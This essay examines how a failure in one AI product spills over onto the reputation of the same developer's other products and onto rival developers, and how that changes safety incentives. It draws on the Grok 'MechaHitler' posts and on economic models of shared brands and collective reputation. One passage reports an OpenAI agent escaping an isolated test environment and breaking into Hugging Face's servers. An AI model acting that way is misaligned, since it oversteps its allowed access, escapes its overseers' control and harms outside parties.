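# Reputational spillover across a developer's AI products and its effect on safety incentives

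## What reputational spillover is and how it could affect spending on safety

Reputational spillover is a change in trust in one product, or in its sales or market value, after a different product fails. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted praise of Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported widespread condemnation. Such an episode could reduce trust in Grok alone, or also in xAI's other products, rival chatbots or AI as a whole.

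Reputational spillover could affect how much AI companies spend on safety. A developer is a company that builds AI systems and sells them or access to them. A failure is a publicly known event in which a product causes harm or behaves in a way its users or the public find unacceptable. A developer's safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and delay it accepts to make failures rarer or less harmful. Its safety incentive is the private gain it expects from one more unit of that investment, including the reputation it keeps. Spillover changes both the size of the loss from a failure and who bears it.

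### Three levels of spillover, and the competitive gain

Within-company spillover occurs when one product's reputation affects the company's other products. After the Grok posts, a business that pays xAI for access to its language model might reconsider, even though the business's own service never posted anything offensive. People link products most easily when they share a brand name, a practice economists call umbrella branding.

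Cross-company spillover is the effect of one company's product on the reputation of its rivals' products. It is harmful when people lose trust in the rivals too. Spillover to AI in general is a change in what people think of AI as a technology after one system fails. It may show up in opinion polls or in support for regulation without affecting sales, and someone who distrusts AI in general may still prefer one developer to another.

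Rivals can also benefit from a failure. People who leave Grok may still want a chatbot, and the business or trust that other companies win from them is the competitive gain. This gain can occur alongside harmful cross-company spillover, which makes both hard to measure. If a rival loses some customers who have given up on chatbots but gains the same number from xAI, its sales stay flat, and someone who sees only the sales figures might conclude that the failure didn't affect it.

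### Why buyers judge one product by another

Buyers have little besides a developer's reputation by which to judge a product's safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compared AI to aviation software, whose safety consumers cannot evaluate directly, and noted that the decisions of neural networks are notoriously hard to explain. Buyers can wait to see how often a product fails after release, but early users then have to discover the failures. Expert buyers are only slightly better placed. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers know what safety problems arose during development and how a model did on internal tests, and outsiders often do not. Even those tests are a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use.

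So buyers fall back on the company's name, the base model (the underlying AI model a product runs on) if they know it, or, failing that, the general category "AI". Each of these cues covers more products than the one before and gives less information about any one of them.

The same ignorance creates moral hazard, the temptation to cut quality or safety when buyers can see the result only later, or not at all. A developer that skips a month of testing saves money now, and its customers find out only if something goes wrong. Reputation is the market's usual remedy, because a company that hopes to sell to the same people for years risks losing those sales. But this works only if buyers notice the failure, trace it to the right company and can switch to a better one. Spillover mostly interferes with the last two conditions.

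### Justified inference and overgeneralisation

A failure in one AI product can be real evidence about another, because both may run on the same model. One model may underlie a chatbot, a coding agent and the services of hundreds of deployers, the companies that build a developer's system into their own products. Bengio and colleagues describe a small number of models underlying applications in healthcare, finance and education, and warn that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Most manufacturers are in a different position, since a fault such as a bad brake part concerns only the cars that contain it, and a recall notice can list them.

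How much evidence is a matter for Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new facts. Let A be the product that failed and B another product:

odds that B is unsafe, after A fails = odds before × P(A fails | B is unsafe) ÷ P(A fails | B is safe)

If A and B have nothing in common, A's failure is equally likely whether or not B is safe, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds that B is unsafe don't change. If both run on one model, the ratio is above 1. Suppose a buyer thinks a coding agent (B) has a 10% chance of being unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a chatbot (A) is three times as likely to fail if the agent is unsafe as if it is safe. When the chatbot fails, the odds that the agent is unsafe rise to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. The buyer is justified in moving to 25%, but jumping to 50% would be overgeneralising. Buyers can also infer too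 little, which seems likely when a deployer sells under its own name and its customers don't know whose model they are using.

In practice the ratio depends on which part failed, and that can be disputed, as in the Grok case. xAI's apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), traced the posts to a code update that was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI called the incident isolated and blamed an outdated line in the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any user's message. If xAI is right, a deployer that writes its own system prompt learns very little about the model from the incident. It does learn something about how xAI checks changes before release,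 and the same checks may well cover xAI's other products.

A few days earlier, Czopek (2025) had given a broader explanation in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* xAI had just told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, and Czopek thought that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed too. If training did contribute, Grok's posts are stronger evidence about xAI's other products. Outsiders had no good way to check whether it did. xAI had a commercial reason to prefer the narrower explanation, though that explanation could still be correct.

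Inferring from one company's AI to another's is often overgeneralisation. A bad line in one company's system prompt is almost no evidence about a competitor's chatbot. But Bengio and colleagues note that models from separate developers may share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways. A flaw in a training method that the whole industry uses should lower trust in the whole industry. Experiments can test whether people make these distinctions. For instance, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether people extend a moral judgement of one AI to all AIs, and *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work in which one poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

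### Two opposed hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that spillover strengthens safety incentives, because a failure costs the company more. In an invented example, an extra round of testing costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a serious failure from 5% to 3%. If a failure would cost the developer only $300 million in lost chatbot sales, the testing saves an expected $6 million, and a developer that cares only about profit skips it. If the failure would also drive away $400 million of business from the coding agent and from deployers, the expected saving rises to $14 million, which is more than the testing costs.

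The second hypothesis is that spillover weakens safety incentives, which it could do in two ways. One is that part of the damage falls on rivals. Suppose buyers decide after the failure that all chatbots are equally bad. Some who would have switched to a competitor now see no reason to, and the developer's loss shrinks from $700 million to, say, $450 million. The testing then saves $9 million, less than it costs. Rivals may have lost hundreds of millions, but the developer's calculation leaves those losses out. Competitive gain strengthens the incentive, because the more readily customers move to a safer rival, the more a failure costs the company responsible.

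Spillover can also affect how much careful firms spend on safety. When buyers cannot tell the members of a group apart, they judge them all by one collective reputation, so a developer that tests thoroughly still loses business whenever a careless rival fails. That loss alone does not lower the return on testing, because the careful firm suffers it whether or not it tests. The incentive to test weakens if the reputation that testing protects becomes less valuable, or if buyers stop paying extra for care they cannot recognise.

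The first hypothesis corresponds only roughly to within-company spillover, and the second only roughly to the other two levels. A company with a trusted name can use it to sell a new product that it has hardly tested, and economists have built formal models of when a shared brand makes such a company more careful and when it lets the company get away with carelessness. Cross-company spillover can push developers towards common standards. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, listed "shared downside" among the factors that favour cooperation on safety. The worse the outcome for everyone when all companies cut corners, they argued, the more reason each has to help prevent it. But the same spillover also raises what they called exposure, the loss to a company that keeps to the standard while others do not. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on how much each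 developer trusts the others to comply. Askell and colleagues reasoned from incentives and did not report what companies have done.

Even if spillover strengthens the incentive to spend on safety, that incentive must still outweigh what the developer could lose by acting on it. As Bengio and colleagues observe, a developer that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It faces that risk regardless of any effect on reputations.

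### Harm to people who are not customers

Both hypotheses assume that the people who react to a failure are people the company wants as customers, but much of the possible harm from AI falls on others. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure, in which the cost of developing a product doesn't reflect all the harm it does to society. They write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and that many potential harms affect third parties. Their example is a system that lets someone make sexual images of a person without that person's consent. The person harmed may never have bought anything from the developer.

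Share prices suggest that companies suffer little reputational damage when they harm people they don't do business with. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied 40 penalties that British financial authorities imposed on listed companies between 2001 and 2011. The authorities normally said nothing in public until a case was over, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together, so the price movement around that day reflected nearly all of the news. The study compared each share's movement over three days with what the wider market would have predicted. In the 26 cases where the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, such as the mis-selling of financial products, shares fell by 2.62% on average. In the 14 cases where it had hurt outsiders, for example through weak controls on money laundering, they rose by a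 statistically insignificant 0.24%. Across the whole sample, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fines, and all of it came from wrongs to people who dealt with the company.

Fourteen cases is not many, and a bank's failure to report its transactions has no very visible victim. Pollution often does, but there too most of the penalty came from the law rather than from lost reputation. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies which broke environmental law lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties would explain. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced this finding, then repeated the analysis on newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

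AI may be a partial exception, because harm to an outsider can also be evidence that the product is dangerous to its buyers. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face was not part of the test, but OpenAI's customers could reasonably ask what such an agent might do on their own networks. A bank's late transaction report would give its depositors little reason for a similar worry. When harm to outsiders also worries buyers, the damage to the developer's reputation may reflect some of that harm. This is unlikely for fake sexual images, because the product has done exactly what its user wanted.

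A developer may face legal consequences even if its customers don't react. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November. The attorney general wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Anyone who accepts that response has a reason to think slightly worse of OpenAI's rivals too.

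### Kinds of evidence

Few figures exist on what AI developers spend on safety before and after a failure, so most of the evidence is indirect. Economic models can show under what assumptions spillover raises or lowers safety investment, but not whether those assumptions hold for AI. Experiments can isolate the effect of a single failure on trust, though they often record only participants' answers to questions, with no money at stake. Sales and share prices reflect what buyers and investors did, but mostly in older industries whose products do not share a base model. The histories of self-driving cars and chatbots are more relevant, but reputation's effect is harder to isolate in them because a company in trouble tends to change several things at once. What companies disclose and do after a failure is the closest evidence on safety investment itself, but a developer repairing its reputation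 has every reason to publicise what it fixes.

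## Models of one company selling several products under one name

Nearly every economic model of a shared brand starts from the threat of lost future sales. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) argue that this threat keeps quality up only if the present value of the profit on future sales exceeds the one-time gain from charging full price for a bad product. The price therefore has to stay above the cost of making a good product, because a company that merely breaks even on future sales loses nothing if they disappear.

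Rasmusen, in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, gives a formula for the lowest price at which buyers can believe a product is good. Suppose, with invented figures, that a product costs $10 to make carelessly and $12 to make carefully, and that the interest rate is 10% per period. The lowest credible price is then $12.20. At that price, a careful company earns $0.20 per period forever, which is worth $2 today. A careless company earns $2.20 once, at the end of the first period, which is also worth $2 today. At any lower price, the company would earn more by being careless, and buyers who understood this would stop trusting it.

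Klein and Leffler, whom Rasmusen quotes, thought that a wide product range could strengthen the threat of lost sales. If customers who receive one bad product buy less of everything the company sells, the company risks all the money it has sunk into its reputation with each product. But a company with two products can also cheat on both. *Optimal Brand Umbrella Size* (Cabral 2007) showed that if buyers always notice bad quality after the purchase, a shared name has no effect on two similar products, because cheating on both doubles the gain as well as the loss. Cabral and others therefore studied cases where buyers sometimes miss bad quality or mistake bad luck for it.

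### When buyers detect only some of the skimping

*Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2004) models a company that sells two products over two periods and fixes the quality of each at the start. Good products never fail. After the first period, buyers discover each bad product with probability d, independently of the other. They pay v per period for a product they believe to be good and nothing for one they believe to be bad. If the products have separate names, buyers learn nothing about one from the other, but if they share a name, buyers treat one failure as proof that both are bad and stop buying both.

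With separate names, the company takes care over a product if care costs no more than d × v, where d is the chance that buyers detect a fault and v is the product's second-period sales. With a shared name, a company that skimps on both products keeps its second-period sales only if buyers miss both faults, which has probability (1 − d)². The most it will spend on care therefore rises to d × (2 − d) × v per product.

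Suppose each of two products has future sales worth 100. Skimping on safety causes a visible failure with probability 0.3, and care prevents failure. Under separate names, the expected loss from skimping on a product is 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the company skimps if doing so saves more than 30. Under one name, any failure ends sales of both. If the company skimps on both, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. The expected loss is then 0.51 × 200 = 102, so the company gains from skimping on both only if it saves more than 51 per product. Skimping on just one product has an expected loss of 0.3 × 200 = 60, so it requires a larger saving per product than skimping on both.

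The gain from the shared name depends heavily on the chance that skimping leads to a visible failure:

| Chance of a visible failure | Threshold per product, separate names | Threshold per product, one name | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 3.96 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 19 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 51 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 99 | 9 |
| 0.98 | 98 | 99.96 | 1.96 |

The threat to a single product's sales is nearly enough to deter skimping when skimping is almost always detected. The shared name doubles that threat, but it remains tiny if skimping is almost never detected. Rare failures are the more worrying case for AI, because a fault with a 2% chance of coming to light justifies spending just under 4 on prevention, even if the harm to people outside the company would be enormous.

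The result also depends on what buyers expect at the start. If they expect bad products, they pay nothing, and the company has no reason to make good ones. Hakenes and Peitz mostly exclude this outcome by assuming that the company and its buyers settle on the best outcome available to them.

The analysis also covers products that differ from each other. A shared name has little effect on the quality of a large product but considerably improves that of a small one, because a fault in the small product now endangers the large one's sales. A company may even sell a product at a loss to support the shared name. In one example, a product costs 5 to make well and brings in only 4 over the two periods. The company sells it anyway because buyers can easily spot faults in it, and putting it under the same name convinces them that a more profitable product is good too.

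A shared name does little, however, to deter skimping on a product whose faults are very hard to detect. If the second product's faults in the illustration came to light with probability 0.02 instead of 0.3, skimping on it would cost the company an expected 0.02 × 200 = 4 even under the shared name. The company would then skimp whenever doing so saved more than 4, and sensible buyers would expect it to. For example, a chatbot's good record would be a weak guarantee of the same developer's tool for screening job applicants, because millions of people can see the chatbot's errors but hardly anyone can see the screening tool's.

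### When products fail despite care

Hakenes and Peitz assume that a product made with care never fails. Without that assumption, a shared name can weaken the incentive to take care. In the illustration, suppose the other product will fail with probability 0.6 whatever the company does. If it fails, the shared name loses its value anyway, so skimping on the first product matters only in the other 40% of cases. Skimping then adds an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.4 × 200 = 24, compared with 30 when the product has its own name. A company that could save 27 by skimping would therefore take care under separate names and skimp under a shared one.

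With two equally valuable products, the shared name weakens the incentive whenever the other product's chance of failure is above one half. The effect also depends on the products' relative value. If the unreliable product had future custom worth 400, the added loss would be 0.3 × 0.4 × 500 = 60, and the shared name would strengthen the incentive. If it were worth only 10, the added loss would be about 13. So a developer that puts its name on a small, failure-prone experiment may have less reason to take care over its main product, provided that buyers would abandon the main product when the experiment failed. Buyers might not do so if the developer had clearly labelled it as an experiment.

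In Cabral's model, which has no final period, the company decides each period whether to pay for care. Products made with care usually work but sometimes fail by chance, and those made without it fail more often, so buyers who see a failure cannot tell whether carelessness or bad luck caused it. When two products share a name, buyers abandon the name for good either after any failure, under a strict rule, or only when both products fail at once, under a lenient one.

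The best arrangement for the company depends on its patience. Economists measure this by the discount factor, the value today of one dollar of profit next period. Take a product that works 90% of the time with care and 60% without, and let care cost a tenth of the price. Cabral's conditions then give these ranges:

| Discount factor | Best arrangement for the company |
|---|---|
| Below 0.21 | None: the company skimps under any name |
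| 0.21 to 0.28 | One name, strict rule |
| 0.28 to 0.65 | Separate names |
| Above 0.65 | One name, lenient rule |

The strict rule makes a rather impatient company take care when nothing else would. But it is expensive because of what Cabral calls a "domino" effect, in which the failure of either product ends sales of both. Even with care, there is a 19% chance of this each period. Under separate names, each product has a 10% chance of failing, and its failure ends only its own sales. A company patient enough to take care without the strict rule is therefore better off with separate names. A very patient company, however, gains from sharing a name, because buyers can forgive a single failure without tempting it to skimp on care.

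Cabral's model also contains a version of the reversed illustration. If a product works 50% of the time with care and 30% without, a careful company has a 25% chance of keeping its shared name under the strict rule, and a careless one has a 9% chance. Care therefore raises the chance by 16 percentage points, compared with 20 for a product with its own name. Care makes less difference under a shared name whenever the two success rates add up to less than 100%, so the effect concerns products that fail often.

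Nocke and Strausz (2022), in *Collective Brand Reputation*, dispute that separate names are best in the middle range. In their model, buyers can respond in proportion to the number of failures. When they can, and one decision-maker controls the quality of all the products, the company does at least as well under a shared name as under separate ones. Cabral's main result is limited to all-or-nothing rules. Real customers probably come closer to a proportional response, since some leave after a failure and others stay. But Nocke and Strausz look for the response that serves the company and its customers best in the long run, and nobody coordinates real customers to respond that way.

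### Adding a product to an existing name

Developers often release a new product under a name that already has a reputation. *Linking Reputations* (Miklós-Thal, 2008) models a company that learns what it would cost to make its new product good, then decides whether to pay and whether to use the old name. Buyers are still unsure how good the old product is. Under some conditions, they can infer from a shared name that the two products are alike, either both good or both bad.

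In that situation, a company with a good existing product has the strongest incentive to invest in the new one, because each product's successes raise buyers' opinion of the other. A company with a bad existing product has the weakest incentive. If its new product is good, it does better to launch it under a new name so that the old product's failures don't hurt sales. If the new product is bad, the company can sell it under the old name, relying on buyers' remaining trust until they find out. Linking the two products carries little risk, since both would probably disappoint buyers. Having this option makes investment less attractive to the company than to a newcomer with no other product.

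In Miklós-Thal's numerical example, good products almost always work and bad ones work 20% of the time. Companies with a good existing product invest with probability 0.68, newcomers with probability 0.37 and companies with a bad existing product with probability 0.35. Compared with being a newcomer, having a good product therefore raises investment much more than having a bad one lowers it, though this could change with other numbers. The result also requires markets of fairly similar size, repeat purchases and buyers who don't yet know much about quality. If it carries over to AI, spillover would widen the gap between careful and careless developers while raising average safety investment.

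*Experience Goods, Umbrella Branding, and Reputation*, a more recent model, shows that a shared name is more effective at keeping quality up when launches are staggered. A company that replaces its whole range at once can lower quality everywhere and collect one round of full-price sales. If it replaces half the range at a time, it still has good products on the market when it launches a bad one. It has already committed to the higher costs of those good products, and it will lose their sales when buyers discover the cheating. A developer that switches all its products to a new AI model on the same day gives up this advantage.

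### Profit to put at risk

The risk of losing sales of its other products deters a company from cheating only if those products earn enough profit to be worth protecting. Rasmusen argues that a company can use one product to guarantee another only if it has a monopoly on at least one. In a competitive market, rivals push the price down to the lowest credible level, $12.20 in the earlier figures. The profit at that price is just enough to stop the company cheating on that product, so none is left to guarantee a second. If the company charged more to have more at stake, a rival selling only the first product would undercut it.

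A monopolist can charge more than the lowest credible price. Suppose it sells its first product for $12.50, which is $0.30 above that price. A second product has the same costs and the same number of buyers, but these buyers will pay no more than $12.10. They could not trust a company that sold only this product, because at $12.10 it would profit more by cheating. They can trust the monopolist at any price down to $11.90, because if it cheated on the second product, it would also lose the extra profit on the first.

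Hakenes and Peitz's company is also a monopolist, and the illustration assumes that each product has future business worth 100. Competition would reduce that sum and, with it, the threshold for care. Several developers sell chatbots, coding agents and access to models, so none has a monopoly in Rasmusen's strict sense. But a developer whose model is ahead of the others, or whose customers find it hard to switch, still earns some extra profit that a shared name can put at risk, though that profit shrinks as rivals catch up.

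But Rasmusen's conclusion may be too strong for AI, because in the model everyone learns each product's quality at the end of each period. If buyers sometimes miss bad quality, two products under one name give them two chances to notice it. A shared name could then make skimping on quality less attractive, even for a company that faces competition.

### Free-riding between divisions

All these models treat the company as a single decision-maker. In practice, the people who decide how carefully to test a product may care mostly about that product's revenue. Nocke and Strausz model a company with a central player, who works on every product, and a local player for each product. A product is good only if both the central player and the local player make an effort. If the products share a name, buyers see only how many of them did well or badly in total.

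Pooling the results makes it easier to discipline the centre. One bad result may be bad luck, but many at once suggest that the centre has skimped. Buyers can therefore punish only the worst outcomes, and they seldom punish a careful centre by mistake. Pooling also makes it harder to discipline the individual divisions. A division that skimps keeps the whole saving but shares the damage with the others. Because the shared name's reputation depends largely on other divisions' results, skimping raises the chance that it collapses by proportionally less than if the division sold under its own name.

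A shared name does at least as well as separate names if only the centre's effort costs money. Separate names do at least as well if only the divisions' local effort costs money, or if both do and the company divides revenue in proportion to each side's costs. The company can improve on the proportional split by giving the divisions a larger share, so that they have more to lose. With that larger share and enough patience, a shared name does better than separate names even if the centre does only a small part of the work. But if local effort matters, there is always a limit to how many products the name can cover.

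At an AI developer, the centre is roughly the people who train and test the base model. The local players are the product teams that write system prompts, decide what an agent may do without permission and choose launch dates. If xAI's account of Grok's antisemitic posts is right, the posts were a local failure that had consequences for every other team using the company's name.

Buyers who can trace a fault to its source reduce the free-riding. Nocke and Strausz mention airlines that learned of problems at Boeing's assembly line in Charleston and refused delivery of aircraft assembled there. In Germany in 2014, an undercover report exposed poor hygiene at Burger King outlets in Cologne. The company tried to blame the individual outlets, but customers associated the report with the whole brand. A large business that buys access to a model may be able to investigate as the airlines did, but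 most chatbot users are more like the restaurant customers.

A developer can also sell through a deployer whose name customers already trust. *You Are Judged by the Company You Keep* (Choi and Peitz, 2016) describes a supplier of unknown quality that enters a market this way, in effect renting the other company's reputation. The deployer has its own reasons to check the model, since its name is the one at risk.

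### One brand or several

Marketing scholars call a company that uses one name for everything a "branded house", and one that gives each product its own name a "house of brands". *A Model of Brand Architecture Choice* (Yu, 2021) examines which is better when buyers cannot observe a company's competence or effort. Buyers judge the company by its record, and when its products share a name, they combine its records in different markets. How much they combine these records depends on how closely related the markets are, both in the technology behind the products and in what customers want.

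Yu finds that a shared name is best in most cases, except when a company's markets are closely related in both respects. A good record in one market then raises sales in the other so much that the company is tempted to work hard on one product and put little effort into the other. Buyers foresee this and pay less for both. Separate names remove the temptation because each product then sells only on its own record. Yu suggests that this may help explain why Procter & Gamble and Unilever, which make high-quality products, introduce new brands in new categories.

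Hakenes and Peitz reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Yu about skimping on one product because their models differ in what buyers learn from. In Hakenes and Peitz's model, buyers learn only from failures, and one failure discredits both products. In Yu's model, buyers learn more from successes. Yu (2020) explains in the *Online Appendix* that only a competent company can produce a good record, while a bad one may come from a competent company that was unlucky. Safety looks more like Hakenes and Peitz's case, since buyers notice a scandal but learn little from a month without one. But people also buy AI products for what they can do. A developer with an impressive chatbot may use the chatbot's reputation to sell a poorly tested agent, which is the coasting that Yu describes.

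### Products that share a model

When a developer's products run on one base model, some safety decisions, such as how carefully to train the model, apply to all of them. This favours a shared name. Nocke and Strausz show that if a company has to make the same effort on every product, a shared name does at least as well as it would if the company could choose its effort for each product separately, and better if the company is patient enough. The developer can't neglect one product and rely on the reputation of the others when it makes decisions about the model itself, though it still can when it sets system prompts and permissions.

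A common model also makes failures coincide, which removes part of the gain that Hakenes and Peitz found. Their result relies on two separate chances of detection, but there is only one if a flaw in the model always shows up in both products together. In the illustration, skimping then has a 0.3 chance of costing 200, an expected loss of 60, or 30 per product. Separate names would give the same 30 per product, because each product would fail under its own name. For most flaws, failures in the two products are probably neither fully independent nor always simultaneous, since a weakness that makes an agent delete files may do nothing visible in a chatbot.

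Cabral's assumption that buyers cannot tell who owns a brand fits AI poorly. Many buyers know which company makes a product even when its name is different, and business customers often also know which AI model it uses. A failure can therefore damage their view of the developer's other products even without a shared name, and a new name protects the developer less than it does in these economic models. Spillover also requires buyers to hear about failures in products they don't use. Hakenes and Peitz point out that a shared name has no effect if each product has its own customers and the two groups never communicate. News coverage probably informs both groups about a public scandal, but is less likely to inform them about a fault that only a few corporate clients have seen.

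Developers change their products after release, so Cabral's model, in which a company makes repeated decisions, is more realistic than Hakenes and Peitz's, in which it chooses quality once. A developer can build its name with careful testing and cut back later. Cabral's model is also more realistic in letting products fail by chance, because chatbots make mistakes however carefully a company tests them. But neither model distinguishes a wrong answer, which most customers tolerate, from a failure serious enough to drive them away. The failure rates in the reversed illustration are plausible for minor errors but far too high for disasters, so the case in which a shared name weakens the incentive probably matters less for the worst harms. In all of these models, a company's failure damages only its own products or those of partners that share its name.

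## Models of rival developers that share a reputation

A failure can also damage rival companies that had no part in it. King, Lenox and Barnett called this a "reputation commons" in 2002, by analogy with a pasture or fishery that any user can spoil for the rest. Barnett and King restate in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that a commons exists only if observers cannot judge a firm's actions independently of its rivals'. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the founding chairman of an American industry body said of companies licensed to run reactors, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

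Rivals can also share punishment. The US government could not work out which firms had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up. Activists targeted Nike and Starbucks over working conditions at their suppliers, although conditions were no worse than at their rivals' suppliers. If outsiders choose their targets regardless of conduct, good conduct gives a company little protection. It would also give a developer little protection against a law that restricted every chatbot because one had failed.

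### An illustration with five developers

Suppose five developers sell similar chatbots and one chatbot has a serious failure. The table shows how profits change in three invented cases.

| What buyers do | Developer that failed | Each of the four rivals | Whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the developer, and trust rivals somewhat less | −100 | −20 | −180 |
| Blame the developer, and move to rivals | −100 | +15 | −40 |
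| Cannot tell developers apart | −20 | −20 | −100 |

Suppose that extra testing would cut the chance of this failure by 10 percentage points. If the failure would also reduce trust in the four rivals, the testing is worth 10 to the developer and 18 to the industry. The developer therefore refuses a test that costs 12, even though the industry would gain from it. The rivals would save 8 between them, so they have a reason to share the cost, provided they can agree to do so and check that the testing took place.

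If customers move to rivals, the testing is still worth 10 to the developer but only 4 to the industry, because rivals gain most of what the developer loses. The developer will therefore pay 7 for a test that protects 4 of industry profit, which is more testing than would maximise industry profit. It may still be too little for the public, since the table leaves out harm to users and everyone else.

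If buyers cannot tell developers apart, the testing is worth 10 to the industry and only 2 to the developer.

The developer has the same incentive whether its rivals lose 20 each or gain 15 each, so harm to rivals does not by itself make the developer less careful. Its incentive falls sharply when buyers don't know whom to blame. If buyers trace a failure to the responsible developer half the time and otherwise blame all five equally, that developer expects to lose 60. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the chance of a correct trace adds 8 to that loss. Safety incentives therefore depend heavily on how well buyers can tell careful developers from careless ones.

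When one of the best-known chatbots fails, buyers can usually tell which developer made it. For example, most people who heard about the "MechaHitler" posts also heard that Grok had written them. Tracing a failure to the developer is harder when it happens in a deployer's product.

### Free-riding in larger groups

In *Collective Reputation and Quality*, Winfree and McCluskey (2005) model a group of identical firms whose buyers cannot trace a product to its maker. The price depends on the group's reputation, which moves gradually towards the average quality of what the firms sell. A firm that improves its product pays the whole cost, but in a group of five it raises the average by only a fifth of the improvement. A firm that sells poor products at the price earned by past quality uses up the shared reputation, much as a fishing boat uses up a shared stock of fish.

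Quality settles where

price gained from slightly more reputation = (1 + r × N ÷ s) × cost of slightly more quality

Here N is the number of firms, r is the interest rate and s is the speed at which buyers learn about quality. Suppose price rises in proportion to reputation, cost rises with the square of quality, r is 0.1 and s is 0.5. With five firms, each chooses 60% of the quality that a single firm would choose, and with ten firms, each chooses 40%. If buyers learn four times as fast, each of five firms chooses 84% of what a single firm would choose at that speed.

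Those figures assume that each firm expects its rivals to lower their quality when the group's reputation falls, which discourages free-riding. If each firm instead took its rivals' quality as given, five firms would choose 20% of the single firm's quality. In the illustration, the developer likewise counts 20% of the loss when buyers cannot tell developers apart.

A minimum standard set at the single firm's level of quality would leave every firm better off, because it would stop them all from free-riding at once. Winfree and McCluskey also consider a threat by the other firms to lower their own quality for a time if the group's reputation falls, to punish whoever cheated. The threat may keep quality high without inspections, but carrying it out damages a reputation that the punishing firms will need later. It would be a bad remedy for AI, since developers would punish a careless rival by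 being less careful themselves.

Winfree and McCluskey apply their model to apple growers in Washington State, who sell under a shared "Washington Apple" sticker. The industry's grading system rewarded colour, shape and size and mostly ignored taste. By the time of the article, the industry was worried that its Red Delicious apples no longer tasted as good and that this was holding down sales. The case fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because growers may have been responding to the grading rules. It does show a danger in minimum standards. Developers that had to pass a common safety test could likewise concentrate on whatever the test measured.

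### How a bad reputation can outlast its cause

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1996) explains how one bad episode can ruin a group's reputation permanently. Buyers in the model know something about each member's record and rely on the group's record for the rest. The model needs this partial knowledge because members would have no reason to behave well if buyers knew nothing about them individually, and buyers who knew everything could ignore the group.

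In Tirole's model, some members of a group always behave honestly, some always cheat, and the rest, called opportunists, cheat when it benefits them. The group can settle into either of two states. In one, the opportunists behave well and buyers trust anyone with no known misconduct, which gives members a reason to keep a clean record. In the other, the opportunists cheat and buyers distrust even members with clean records, so the opportunists gain nothing by behaving well and continue to cheat. Tirole's main example is corruption, but the reasoning also applies to product safety.

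Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of developers are always careful, 10% never are, and 50% are careful only when it is profitable. Each year newcomers replace a tenth of all developers. Buyers have a 50% chance of finding out that a developer has been careless in the past, and they pay full price only if they are at least 80% sure that it will be careful now. In the good state, where the developers who respond to profit are careful, buyers are 94% sure that a developer with no known lapse will be careful.

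Now suppose something tempts every opportunist to skimp for a single year. In a simple version of Tirole's model, those who have skimped once keep doing so, because further lapses do not make exposure any more likely. Even if every opportunist among the newcomers took care, buyers' confidence would be only 62% the next year and would not reach 80% until the eighth. A newcomer facing seven years of distrust may well decide that care isn't worthwhile. If all the opportunists who enter decide this, the share of careless developers never falls, and buyers' confidence stays at 55%. Newcomers then suffer from what Tirole calls "the original sin of their elders" long after those elders have left.

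A one-period crackdown can fail for the same reason. It stops the cheating during that period, but newcomers still expect years of suspicion afterwards. Tirole offers this as an example and does not prove that bad reputations are generally harder to reverse than good ones.

The permanent damage in Tirole's model depends on buyers not knowing how long a member of the group has been in business. If they knew that a developer had entered after the bad year, they would have no reason to hold that year against it. Buyers can easily learn when the leading AI developers started and what each has released. The result is more plausible for small deployers, because few customers know their histories.

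### When a shared reputation helps

Sharing a reputation can also make firms more careful. *The benefit of collective reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2019) compares two firms that sell under separate names with two that share a name, so that buyers cannot tell them apart. Each firm is either competent or incompetent, and only a competent firm can improve its quality by investing. Buyers see the last two results under each name, whether the name belongs to one firm or to the pair.

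Free-riding still weakens the incentive to invest, but a shared name counteracts complacency. A firm with its own name and an excellent record gains little from another good result, because buyers are already nearly certain that it is competent, so it may stop investing and rely on its reputation. Buyers can never be that certain about either firm under a shared name, so another good result still improves their opinion. Neeman and colleagues find that a shared name gives the stronger incentive if firms are impatient enough, because the benefit of sharing comes sooner than the harm from free-riding, although very impatient firms invest little under either arrangement.

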